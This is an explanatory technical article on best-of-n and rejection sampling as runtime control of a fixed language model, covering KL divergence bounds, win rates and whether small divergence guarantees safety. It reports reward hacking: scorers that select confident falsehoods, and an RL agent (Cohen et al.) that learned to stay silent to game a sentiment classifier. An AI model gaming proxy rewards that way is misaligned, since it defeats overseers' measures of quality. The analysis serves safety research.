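# Best-of-n and Rejection Sampling as Runtime Control over a Fixed Language Model

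## Selecting among the outputs of an unchanged model

Best-of-n sampling and sampling until acceptance steer a language model without changing its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. In best-of-n sampling, a program sends the same prompt to the model n times, a scoring function rates the n responses, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. Sampling until acceptance draws responses one at a time and releases the first that passes a check. Developers use such methods to get better answers from a finished model. Researchers also use best-of-n to study what happens when someone optimizes hard for an imperfect measure, because its mathematics is simple enough to work out almost completely.

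### Responses and scores

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses for each prompt. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the probability of response y given prompt x as π(y|x). Two runs on the same prompt are two draws from this distribution and will usually differ. How much they differ depends on the sampling settings, above all the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. At temperature zero every run gives practically the same text, so there is no meaningful choice between responses.

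The *fixed model* is the language model whose weights stay the same during selection. Formally, it is the reference distribution from which the responses are sampled. It may have had any amount of training beforehand.

A *scorer* is any function that takes a response to a prompt and returns a number, or a pass or fail. Examples include a test suite that runs generated code, a classifier that flags dangerous content, and a second language model instructed to grade the first. Much of the literature uses a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The gap between two scores usually represents the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of one point means a person would prefer it about 73% of the time. Adding ten to every score would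 not change these predictions, so a threshold such as "accept anything above zero" has no meaning until somebody decides what zero stands for.

### The two procedures on one prompt

Best-of-n runs as follows:

1. Draw n independent responses from the fixed model.
2. Score each of them.
3. Release the one with the highest score and discard the others.

Sampling until acceptance needs a pass mark as well:

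1. Draw one response from the fixed model.
2. If the scorer passes it, release it and stop.
3. If not, discard it and go back to the first step.

In practice, the second procedure also needs a limit on the number of tries and a fallback output, such as a refusal, to release if they all fail.

This example uses an invented model that can give only five responses to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", and an invented scorer that gives higher scores to detailed, confident responses. The last two columns show how often each response is returned under best-of-4, and under sampling until acceptance with a pass mark of 0.5.

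| Response | Fixed model | Score | Best-of-4 | Until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I don't know." | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B: "Sydney." | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C: "Canberra." | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| D: "Canberra, the seat of parliament since 1927." | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| E: "Sydney, the capital since 1901, as any atlas confirms." | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Suppose the draws are C, A, D, C, in that order. Best-of-4 compares all four and releases D. Sampling until acceptance releases C after the first draw, because C clears the pass mark, and stops before drawing D.

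*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula behind the best-of-4 column for the case where no two responses tie. Best-of-4 releases D when all four draws score no higher than D and at least one of them is D. The chance that all four score at or below D is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and the chance that all four score strictly below D is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. The chance of releasing D is the difference, about 0.29. In general, if F(y) is the probability that one draw scores at or below response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly below, then best-of-n releases y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

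This formula uses only the order of the scores. If the scorer had given E 900 instead of 0.9, the column would be the same.

Sampling until acceptance keeps the passing responses in their original proportions. A single draw passes with probability 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is the acceptance probability p, and each passing response ends up with its old probability divided by 0.45. C therefore remains three times as likely as D. Under best-of-4, C is only about one and a half times as likely as D, because best-of-n favors higher scores even among responses that are all good enough.

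Writers use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI uses "best-of-n", "rejection sampling" and "reranking" interchangeably in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, uses "rejection sampling" for a training recipe that generates many completions, keeps those a reward model ranks highest, and fine-tunes the starting model on them. This recipe changes the model's weights, whereas best-of-n leaves them unchanged. In the older statistical sense, rejection sampling accepts or discards each draw, which is closer to sampling until acceptance. It is safest to reserve "best-of-n" for taking the top scorer among a set number of draws, to use "sampling until acceptance" for releasing the first draw that passes,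 and to check which method "rejection sampling" refers to when it appears in a paper's title or methods section.

### Proxy reward and true reward

In the Australian example, a false answer gets the highest score. The *proxy reward* is the score that the selection procedure uses, and the *true reward* is the desired quality that this score approximates. OpenAI's post describes a typical case in which developers want responses that are helpful and factually accurate. Checking either quality takes careful human work, so they train a reward model to predict human judgments and optimize its predictions instead. Even human judgments can miss what matters. Many experiments use a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, so that researchers can measure both quantities on every response.

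Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the learned reward plus an error term that varies by response. A reward model with a small average error can still cause trouble if its error is large on the responses that optimization selects. If true reward in the example is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the scorer ranks four of the five responses sensibly and misranks one, which the fixed model produces only 5% of the time. Best-of-4 releases that response 19% of the time, but it still raises the share of correct answers (C and D together) from 40% to 72%.

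### Measuring the change in nats

Comparing selection with other methods requires a measure of how much the output distribution has changed. The standard one is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For each output, take its *likelihood ratio*, the probability after selection divided by the probability under the fixed model. Take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over outputs using the new probabilities as weights:

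KL = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / π(y) )

where q is the new distribution and π the fixed model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A KL divergence of zero means that the two distributions are identical.

Beirami and colleagues use a model with only two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-2 returns the bad one only if both draws are bad, so the probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the KL divergence is

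0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

With sampling until acceptance, every released response has the same likelihood ratio, 1/p, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). For the Australian prompt, this is ln(1/0.45), or 0.80 nats, compared with 0.59 nats for best-of-4.

The main alternative to selection is *fine-tuning*, which changes the weights. In the form that matters for the comparison, reinforcement learning against a scorer, the model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training signal for response y is then

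r(y) − β · ln( q(y) / π(y) )

where r is the score, q is the model under training, π is the starting model and β sets how heavily drift counts. Averaged over the responses of the model under training, the second term is β times the KL divergence. So the same quantity that describes best-of-n after the fact is a cost that this kind of fine-tuning pays explicitly. The two also use the scorer differently. Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, while the penalized objective trades their size against drift.

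### What "runtime control" means

Selection is a form of runtime control because it acts when the model runs, after training has finished. The model's probability of producing each response on a given draw stays the same, and only the choice of which response to release changes. Selection therefore cannot release a response to which the model gives probability zero, however large n is and however good the scorer.

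Leaving the model unchanged also makes the method easy to apply. Selection requires only samples and scores, so a customer can run best-of-n through a paid API without access to the weights. An operator can use a large n for one request and n = 1 for the next, or replace the scorer quickly, and turning selection off restores the original model's behavior exactly. But anyone who gets the samples before selection also sees the original model's behavior.

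Best-of-n generates and scores n outputs for every answer it delivers, so the compute per answer grows in proportion to n. The draws are independent and can run in parallel, so the user need not wait n times as long. Fine-tuning instead takes a large amount of compute once, then a single generation per answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Best-of-n avoids that training but still needs a scorer. If the scorer is a reward model, building it means collecting human comparisons and training on them.

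### Origins and present use

Best-of-n entered work on language models and human feedback largely through two OpenAI projects. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. Their main results came from reinforcement learning, but they also used best-of-n as a simple way to test how different scorers performed under increasing optimization. When they optimized for ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimized for the reward models. A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-n part of the finished system. The model answered questions by searching the web. It produced 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The largest version ran 64 separate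 browsing sessions per question, each with up to 100 actions. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, a wider margin than reinforcement learning achieved against the same reward model.

By 2025 AI companies were reporting benchmark results with and without this kind of selection. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes drawing many independent attempts and choosing among them by majority vote, by asking a second copy of the model, or with a learned scoring function. (Majority voting is not a scorer as defined above, because an answer's standing depends on the other draws.) With computing equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The deployed model did not offer this option. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic combined rejection sampling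 and best-of-n on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software engineering problems. It drew several attempts, discarded any code change that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. With selection, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

The AI code editor Cursor offers ordinary users a form of best-of-n with a language model as the scorer. In version 2.2, announced in December 2025, when a user sets several coding agents to work on the same task in parallel, the editor waits for all of them to finish, evaluates every solution and recommends one, with a comment explaining the choice. According to a reply in the announcement's forum thread, the judge examines the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that it is correct, but does not specifically optimize for style,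 code size or cost. The feature differs from standard best-of-n in that the user makes the final decision and the agents may run on different models, in which case there is no single fixed model. Other products come close to the method, but it is unclear how they choose an answer. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, for example, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel computation at answering time, which could end in a vote or a merged answer instead of a pick by score.

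Best-of-n can move the fixed model's output distribution by at most about log n nats, though it takes some care to say what this bound protects against. Selection needs modest compute when acceptable responses are common, but can need an impractical amount when they are rare. If the scorer is wrong, drawing more samples can make the results worse. On the Australian prompt, best-of-4 gives a correct answer 72% of the time, best-of-16 44%, and best-of-64 less than 4%, because with 64 draws the confident falsehood about Sydney is almost always present and almost always selected.

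## How far best-of-n moves the output distribution

The KL divergence of the best-of-n output distribution from the fixed model's is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, for every prompt, fixed model and scorer. This bound grows slowly, so multiplying n by ten adds at most about 2.3 nats. The proof is short because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

### Turning scores into percentiles

We assume for now that no two responses tie and that each response is extremely unlikely, as most long responses are. For a given prompt, a response's percentile u is the fraction of the fixed model's probability on responses that score no higher than it does, so a response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model produces. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, just as a student picked at random is equally likely to be at any percentile of the class. Best-of-n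 therefore amounts to drawing n uniform random numbers and keeping the largest, whatever the prompt, model or scorer.

The divergence then follows in four steps:

1. The largest of n draws is at or below u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ.
2. The density of the largest draw is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the likelihood ratio of a response at percentile u.
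4. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new density:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du

The last integral is the average of log u for the winning draw. It equals −1/n, which leaves KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Step 3 also gives the change in probability at each percentile. Under best-of-4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, a median response half as likely, and a response at the 25th percentile one sixteenth as likely. Responses become more likely above about the 63rd percentile and less likely below it.

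OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as roughly taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Keeping exactly the top 1/n would make each surviving response n times as likely, for a divergence of log n. For large n, the divergence of best-of-n is almost one nat lower, because the best draw lands in the top 1/n only about 63% of the time.

| n | log n | Bound on KL (nats) | Most probability that can move |
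|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 78% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 99% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | over 99.9% |

The last row is there because, in OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could move the model roughly 10 nats before the true reward began to fall.

The right-hand column shows the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any set of responses can change, using a formula from Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Best-of-64 can raise a kind of response from 6% of outputs to 98%, even though the KL divergence is only about three nats. Mroueh also bounds the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the fixed model's own responses instead of the selected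 ones. That bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 59 nats at n = 64. It grows almost in proportion to n because best-of-n makes low-scoring responses extremely rare, and this direction weights them by how often the fixed model produces them. The usual direction grows only logarithmically because it gives those responses almost no weight.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

For several years researchers treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence and plotted their results against it. OpenAI's post had given the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because every response they can give is a string of tokens with positive probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that for language models the formula is only an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far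 smaller.

The proof starts from the formula for the chance of releasing response y, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. On the percentile scale, y now occupies the interval from F⁻(y) to F(y) rather than a single point. The interval's width is π(y), the fixed model's probability of y. The curve n·uⁿ⁻¹ rises across this interval, but y has only one likelihood ratio, which is the curve's average height over the interval.

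In the two-output model from the previous section, each output has probability 1/2 and so covers half of the scale. With n = 2 the curve is 2u. It rises from 0 to 1 over the bad output's half, averaging 0.5, and from 1 to 2 over the good output's half, averaging 1.5. These averages are the likelihood ratios that gave 0.131 nats. The formula gives 0.193 nats because it also includes the variation within each half, which a model with only two outputs doesn't have.

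Averaging the likelihood ratio in this way can never raise the KL divergence. The divergence is the average of x·log x over the percentile scale, where x is the likelihood ratio. Because x·log x is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing a range of x values with their average lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) apply this argument to each response in turn in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

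Mroueh reaches the same bound through the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that passing two distributions through the same operation cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here the operation takes a point on the percentile scale and returns the response that covers it. When many points lead to the same response, some of the difference between the two distributions disappears. This proof also covers infinitely many possible outputs and tied scores, as long as the choice among tied responses follows the fixed model's proportions, as random selection among them does.

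In the coin example, the formula's error grows with n. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4, the exact divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. By n = 16, the exact divergence equals log 2 (0.693) to three decimal places. It never exceeds log 2, because an output that starts with probability 1/2 can become at most twice as likely. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, more than eight times the exact value.

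The divergence also levels off for the Australian prompt from the previous section, but at a higher value. The top-scoring response has probability 0.05, so the limit is log(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats. At n = 64 the divergence is 2.81 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. At n = 1,000 it is 3.00 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

A simpler argument gives the slightly weaker bound log n without assumptions about ties or point masses. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability on one draw. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, and its average logarithm is at most log n. *ExpBoN* (2026) proves the same limit on the ratio for a version of best-of-n that adds random noise to the scores before choosing.

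### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from the fixed model are identical. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, this bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs among them. The formula is therefore nearly exact when repeats are very unlikely.

The chance that two draws match is at most δ, the largest probability that the model assigns to any single response, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1. Long free-form answers easily meet this condition. If the most likely response to a prompt is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.8, then δ is about 2 in 10 billion, and the formula is off by less than 0.001 nats even at n = 1,000.

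The formula can be loose when answers are short. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 at temperature one. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. They hand-picked the prompts, and their scorers favored either short responses or ones the model was already likely to produce, both of which tend to put a common response at the top. The experiment is good evidence that the formula can be loose for a real model, but it does not measure how often this happens.

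Lowering the temperature has a similar effect because it concentrates probability on fewer responses, which raises δ. At temperature zero, all the samples are identical, so the divergence from the model at that temperature is zero, but the formula still gives 3.17 nats for n = 64.

Tied scores limit the divergence even when every response is long and unique. Suppose the scorer is a test suite that half of a model's programs pass. It assigns only two scores, so best-of-n picks at random among any programs that pass. The divergence is then the same as for the fair coin, with a ceiling of 0.69 nats. For a pass rate p, the ceiling is log(1/p), which is the divergence of sampling until a program passes the same suite.

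The true curve can also rise in stages. In an example constructed by Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence soon flattens near log 4, or 1.39 nats, because the best of the four common outputs is selected almost every time. It climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear among the draws. It then levels off at log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. The formula's smooth curve matches neither the plateau nor the second climb.

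### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence would require the score and probability of every possible response. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only one number from each run of best-of-n, namely ε, the fixed model's probability of the response that won. The estimate treats the winner as if it were the best response the model could ever give. The winner then fills the top ε of the percentile scale as a single block, and the smooth curve applies below it:

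d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] / ε)

The first term covers everything below the block, and the second covers the block itself. When ε is tiny, the expression reduces to log n − (n−1)/n. When ε is large compared with 1/n, it approaches log(1/ε), the ceiling described above. For the fair coin at n = 4, the expression gives 0.50 nats. The true value is 0.46, and the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 0.64.

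The estimate never exceeds the formula. If ε is the probability of the response that actually has the highest score, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. In practice nobody knows whether the winner of a given run is that response, so the authors conjecture that the average of d(ε) over many runs is still an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases produced no counterexample. The estimate from a single run may be misleading, because estimates can vary a lot when a rare high-scoring response appears in only some runs.

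For sampling until acceptance, the same authors found an even simpler estimate that requires no probabilities. If the first acceptable response arrives on try M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M−1) nats. A success on the first try gives 0 nats, and a success on the fourth gives 1.83. The expected value of this sum is exactly log(1/p).

A program can also apply best-of-n piece by piece, drawing n versions of the next stretch of text, keeping the best, and continuing from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound of log n − (n−1)/n then applies to each piece, so the total is at most that bound times the average number of pieces. Best-of-4 on each of ten pieces can move the distribution by up to 6.4 nats, while generating about as much text as best-of-4 on whole responses. Ordinary best-of-n would need n of about 1,600 to move it that far. The piecewise method needs a scorer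 that can judge unfinished responses.

### Win rate against the fixed model

The win rate is the probability that a response from best-of-n outscores a fresh response from the fixed model, with a tie counting as half a win. It is at most n/(n+1). The comparison uses n+1 independent draws from the model, n for best-of-n and one for the fresh response. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh response wins with probability 1/(n+1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Ties cannot raise best-of-n's win rate above this, because a fresh response tied for first gets half a win, and picking the winner at random from the tied responses would give it at most a 1/2 chance.

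This caps the win rate at 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Most of the gain comes at small n. Going from n = 2 to n = 4 adds 13 percentage points and 0.44 nats, whereas going from n = 64 to n = 1,000 adds about 1.4 points and 2.7 nats.

The win-rate cap is nearly exact when nδ is small, which is a milder condition than the KL formula's requirement that n²δ be small. With the fair coin, the win rate rises only to 75% as n grows, because the selected output becomes almost certain to be good but still ties with the half of the fixed model's outputs that are also good.

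These wins are judged by the same scorer that made the selection, and people may disagree with its ranking. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won 68% of the time with human judges, well below the 98.5% that the scorer's own ranking would allow.

Sampling until acceptance has a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence, but a higher one at the same average number of draws. Its win rate against the fixed model is 1 − p/2, where p is the probability that a draw passes the threshold. The accepted response beats a response from the fixed model that fails the threshold and is evenly matched with one that passes. Matching best-of-4's divergence of 0.64 nats requires p = 0.53, which gives a win rate of 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4, and takes 1.9 draws on average. With an average of four draws, p is 0.25, the win rate is 87.5%, and the divergence is 1.39 nats.

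### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

To judge whether best-of-n uses its nats well, compare it with the highest average score that any distribution could reach at the same KL divergence. The distribution that reaches it is the *exponentially tilted* one:

q\*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β controls the strength of the tilt. A large β leaves the fixed model's output distribution almost unchanged, and a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses.

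This is also the ideal solution to the penalized objective for fine-tuning from the previous section. Solving the definition of q\* for r(y) and substituting the result into that objective gives

average score − β · KL(q, π) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, q\*)

where KL(q, π) is the divergence of q from π. The term β · log Z does not depend on q. The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the unique best choice. It follows that no distribution equally far from the fixed model can have a higher average score, because it would then beat q\* on the objective as well.

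On the Australian prompt, best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.41 to 0.685. The tilted distribution with the same divergence, 0.59 nats, reaches 0.691. Best-of-4 therefore achieves about 98% of the improvement possible at that divergence, even though, unlike the tilt, it uses only the ranking of the scores and not their size.

Mroueh proves that if the scores under the fixed model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). The tilt reaches this limit when the scores are normally distributed. For such scores, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats and raises the average by 1.77σ, which is 92% of the 1.92σ limit. Best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24σ, which is 94% of the 3.44σ limit.

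Gui and colleagues ask the same question about win rate. Because win rate depends only on percentiles, they replace the score in the tilt with its percentile u. The optimal density is then proportional to e^(cu), where c sets the strength of the tilt, while best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Both densities increase with u, and their win rates are almost equal. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the optimum has a win rate of 67.6% and best-of-2 has 66.7%, and it shrinks as n grows. Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks the number of draws at random, comes even closer to the optimum. The result assumes continuous scores without ties, but Gui and colleagues show that the error from this assumption vanishes as the probability of the most likely response goes to zero.

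Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with the win-rate optimum on a model with three outputs, of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. At each divergence, the two achieved very close win rates, but they could give quite different probabilities to the three outputs.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) studies whether the two distributions converge. It assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The number of samples grows exponentially with the response length m, as n = e^(km), so the bound allows about k nats per token. As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero, though the total divergence can still grow. The assumptions are strong, because in real models each token depends on the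 ones before it, and a reward model usually scores the response as a whole. The sample sizes are also large, with a 100-token response requiring about 22,000 draws at 0.1 nats per token.

Their numerical checks are in some ways more encouraging because they do not depend on long responses. For randomly generated models and scorers with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

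*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removes the assumption that tokens are independent. It treats the language model as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends on a limited window of recent tokens, and the score as a sum over pairs of neighboring steps. The per-token divergence again goes to zero. This result covers scorers that penalize repetition, because repetition shows up within a short window, but it may not cover a scorer that checks whether an essay's conclusion follows from its opening.

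The same paper shows exactly when best-of-n and the tilted distribution coincide for a single output with continuous scores. Scores must have a maximum, and a response's distance below it must follow an exponential distribution with a suitable scale. The factor uⁿ⁻¹ from best-of-n then becomes an exponential function of the score, as the tilt requires. In a discrete version with d equally likely outputs, the paper finds that the divergence between the two methods shrinks in proportion to 1/d². For n = 10 and d = 100, the divergence is about 0.00002 nats.

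Evidence for realistic models at moderate n therefore comes more from the win-rate result and numerical examples than from the limit theorems. Mroueh bounds the distance between best-of-n and the tilt for finite n and bounded scores, but the bound is too loose to show that the two are close. One of its factors grows so quickly as the tilt sharpens that the bound is at least 41 nats at n = 64.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies how far algorithms that can only draw samples and have them scored fall short of a better policy. In this setting, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when success is measured by win rate, but not when it is measured by expected reward.

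*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* responds to earlier claims that best-of-n is almost optimal by pointing out that how useful this is depends on the scorer. The tilted distribution is optimal for the scores it is given, including the wrong ones. On the Australian prompt, the tilt that slightly beats best-of-4 on average score also returns the confident falsehood about Sydney more often (24% of the time, compared with 19%).

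## What a small KL divergence does and does not guarantee

The log n bound looks like a safety guarantee. Beirami and colleagues suggest that it may help compliance and risk-management teams to ensure that the model they serve has not drifted too far from a safe one. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The fixed model is mostly harmless.
2. Best-of-n stays within log n nats of the fixed model.
3. A distribution that is close to another in KL divergence behaves similarly.
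4. So best-of-n is mostly harmless.

The previous section proved the log n bound on KL divergence. That bound is only weak support for concluding that best-of-n behaves like the fixed model, because a few nats are enough to make a very rare output common. Best-of-n also satisfies a stronger bound, which does support this conclusion for rare harms in a single selection. The stronger bound gives little protection when harm builds up over many selections, and none when the fixed model is itself harmful.

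### What a KL budget alone allows

Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the fixed model, and some other distribution may lie anywhere within 3.17 nats of it, which is the bound for best-of-64. How likely can that distribution make the harmful response? Group all responses into two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Grouping can only lower the KL divergence, so the largest possible probability q solves

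q · ln(q / 0.000001) + (1−q) · ln((1−q) / 0.999999) = 3.17

The solution is q ≈ 0.27. A distribution can stay within the budget and still produce the harmful response 27% of the time, about 270,000 times as often as the fixed model. It does this by reducing the probability of every other response by about a quarter.

This is possible because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which grows slowly. For a budget of D nats and a base probability p, the equation implies that q is at most (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p), which is 28% here. Making the harmful response a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, only lowers the exact maximum from 27% to 13%.

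As long as the KL divergence is finite, an output that is impossible under the fixed model stays impossible. A small divergence also limits how much probabilities can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses can change by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits every change to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules anything out. The formula for best-of-n gives more than 2 nats once n reaches 20.

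Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show what an optimizer can do with such a budget. They fine-tuned an agent built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher chatting with a student, played by unmodified Mixtral. The agent earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The agent's design strictly limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over each 256-token conversation.

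With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral would also predict more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved the same way with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

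Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, an optimal agent raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward. A limit of 1% would let the agent move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the fixed model would never take that action.

### The likelihood ratio never exceeds n

Best-of-n cannot produce the 27% distribution, because, as the previous section showed, it makes no response more than n times as likely. If the fixed model produces harmful responses with probability p, the chance that best-of-n returns one is at most the chance that one appears among the n draws:

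1 − (1−p)ⁿ ≤ np

With p at one in a million and n = 64, the bound is 0.0064%. It holds for every scorer, including one an attacker designed to select harmful responses, which would reach the bound exactly. It also holds for any set of responses, so nobody has to list the harmful ones in advance.

| Harmful probability under the fixed model | Most that 3.17 nats allow | Most that best-of-64 allows |
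|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42% | 0.64% |
| 1 in a million | 27% | 0.0064% |
| 1 in a billion | 18% | 0.0000064% |

A KL divergence limit would have to be about 0.0002 nats to guarantee the 0.0064% figure on its own, roughly 1/16,000 of the one used by best-of-64.

As the first row of the table shows, the bound is useful only for harms much rarer than 1 in n. With a bad enough scorer, best-of-64 can raise the rate of a harm from 1% to 47%, so even here "behaves similarly" is the wrong description. Request volume also matters, because rare harms add up. A service that answers a million requests a day with a harm rate of one in a million can expect one harmful answer a day without selection, and up to 64 with best-of-64.

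By the same reasoning, if each response has a nonnegative amount of harm, the average harm under best-of-n is at most n times the average under the fixed model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* applies this to scorer mistakes. If the scorer and the true reward rank a fraction ε of random response pairs differently, they rank at most a fraction nε differently when each pair compares a best-of-n response with a fresh one. At ε = 1%, this bound reaches 100% at n = 100, so it guarantees nothing from there on.

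The bound applies only if harm is counted separately from benefit. Suppose a fixed model does great damage in one response per thousand and equally great good in another one per thousand. Its average effect is zero, so a bound of 64 times that average would also be zero. But under best-of-64, a bad scorer could raise the rate of damaging responses to 6% and almost never select the beneficial ones.

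### Why "log n" conceals this

The limit on the likelihood ratio is a stronger guarantee than the log n bound it implies, because KL divergence is only an average of the log of that ratio. A divergence of 3.17 nats can come from many responses that each became up to 64 times as likely, or from one that became 270,000 times as likely while the rest barely changed, so the divergence alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

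The difference shows up in the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order in which higher orders give more weight to large likelihood ratios. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and as the order goes to infinity the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. Mroueh bounds the whole family for best-of-n. At n = 64 the bound is 3.17 nats at order 1, 3.47 at order 2, and 4.16 (log 64) in the limit. The distribution that produces the harmful response 27% of the time also has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, but its divergence is 11.2 nats at order 2 and 12.5 in the limit.

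The ratio bound appeared in work on *quantilizers* before best-of-n became popular with language models. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as an "error-tolerant framework for software agents". Picking from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the average hidden harm rises at most tenfold.

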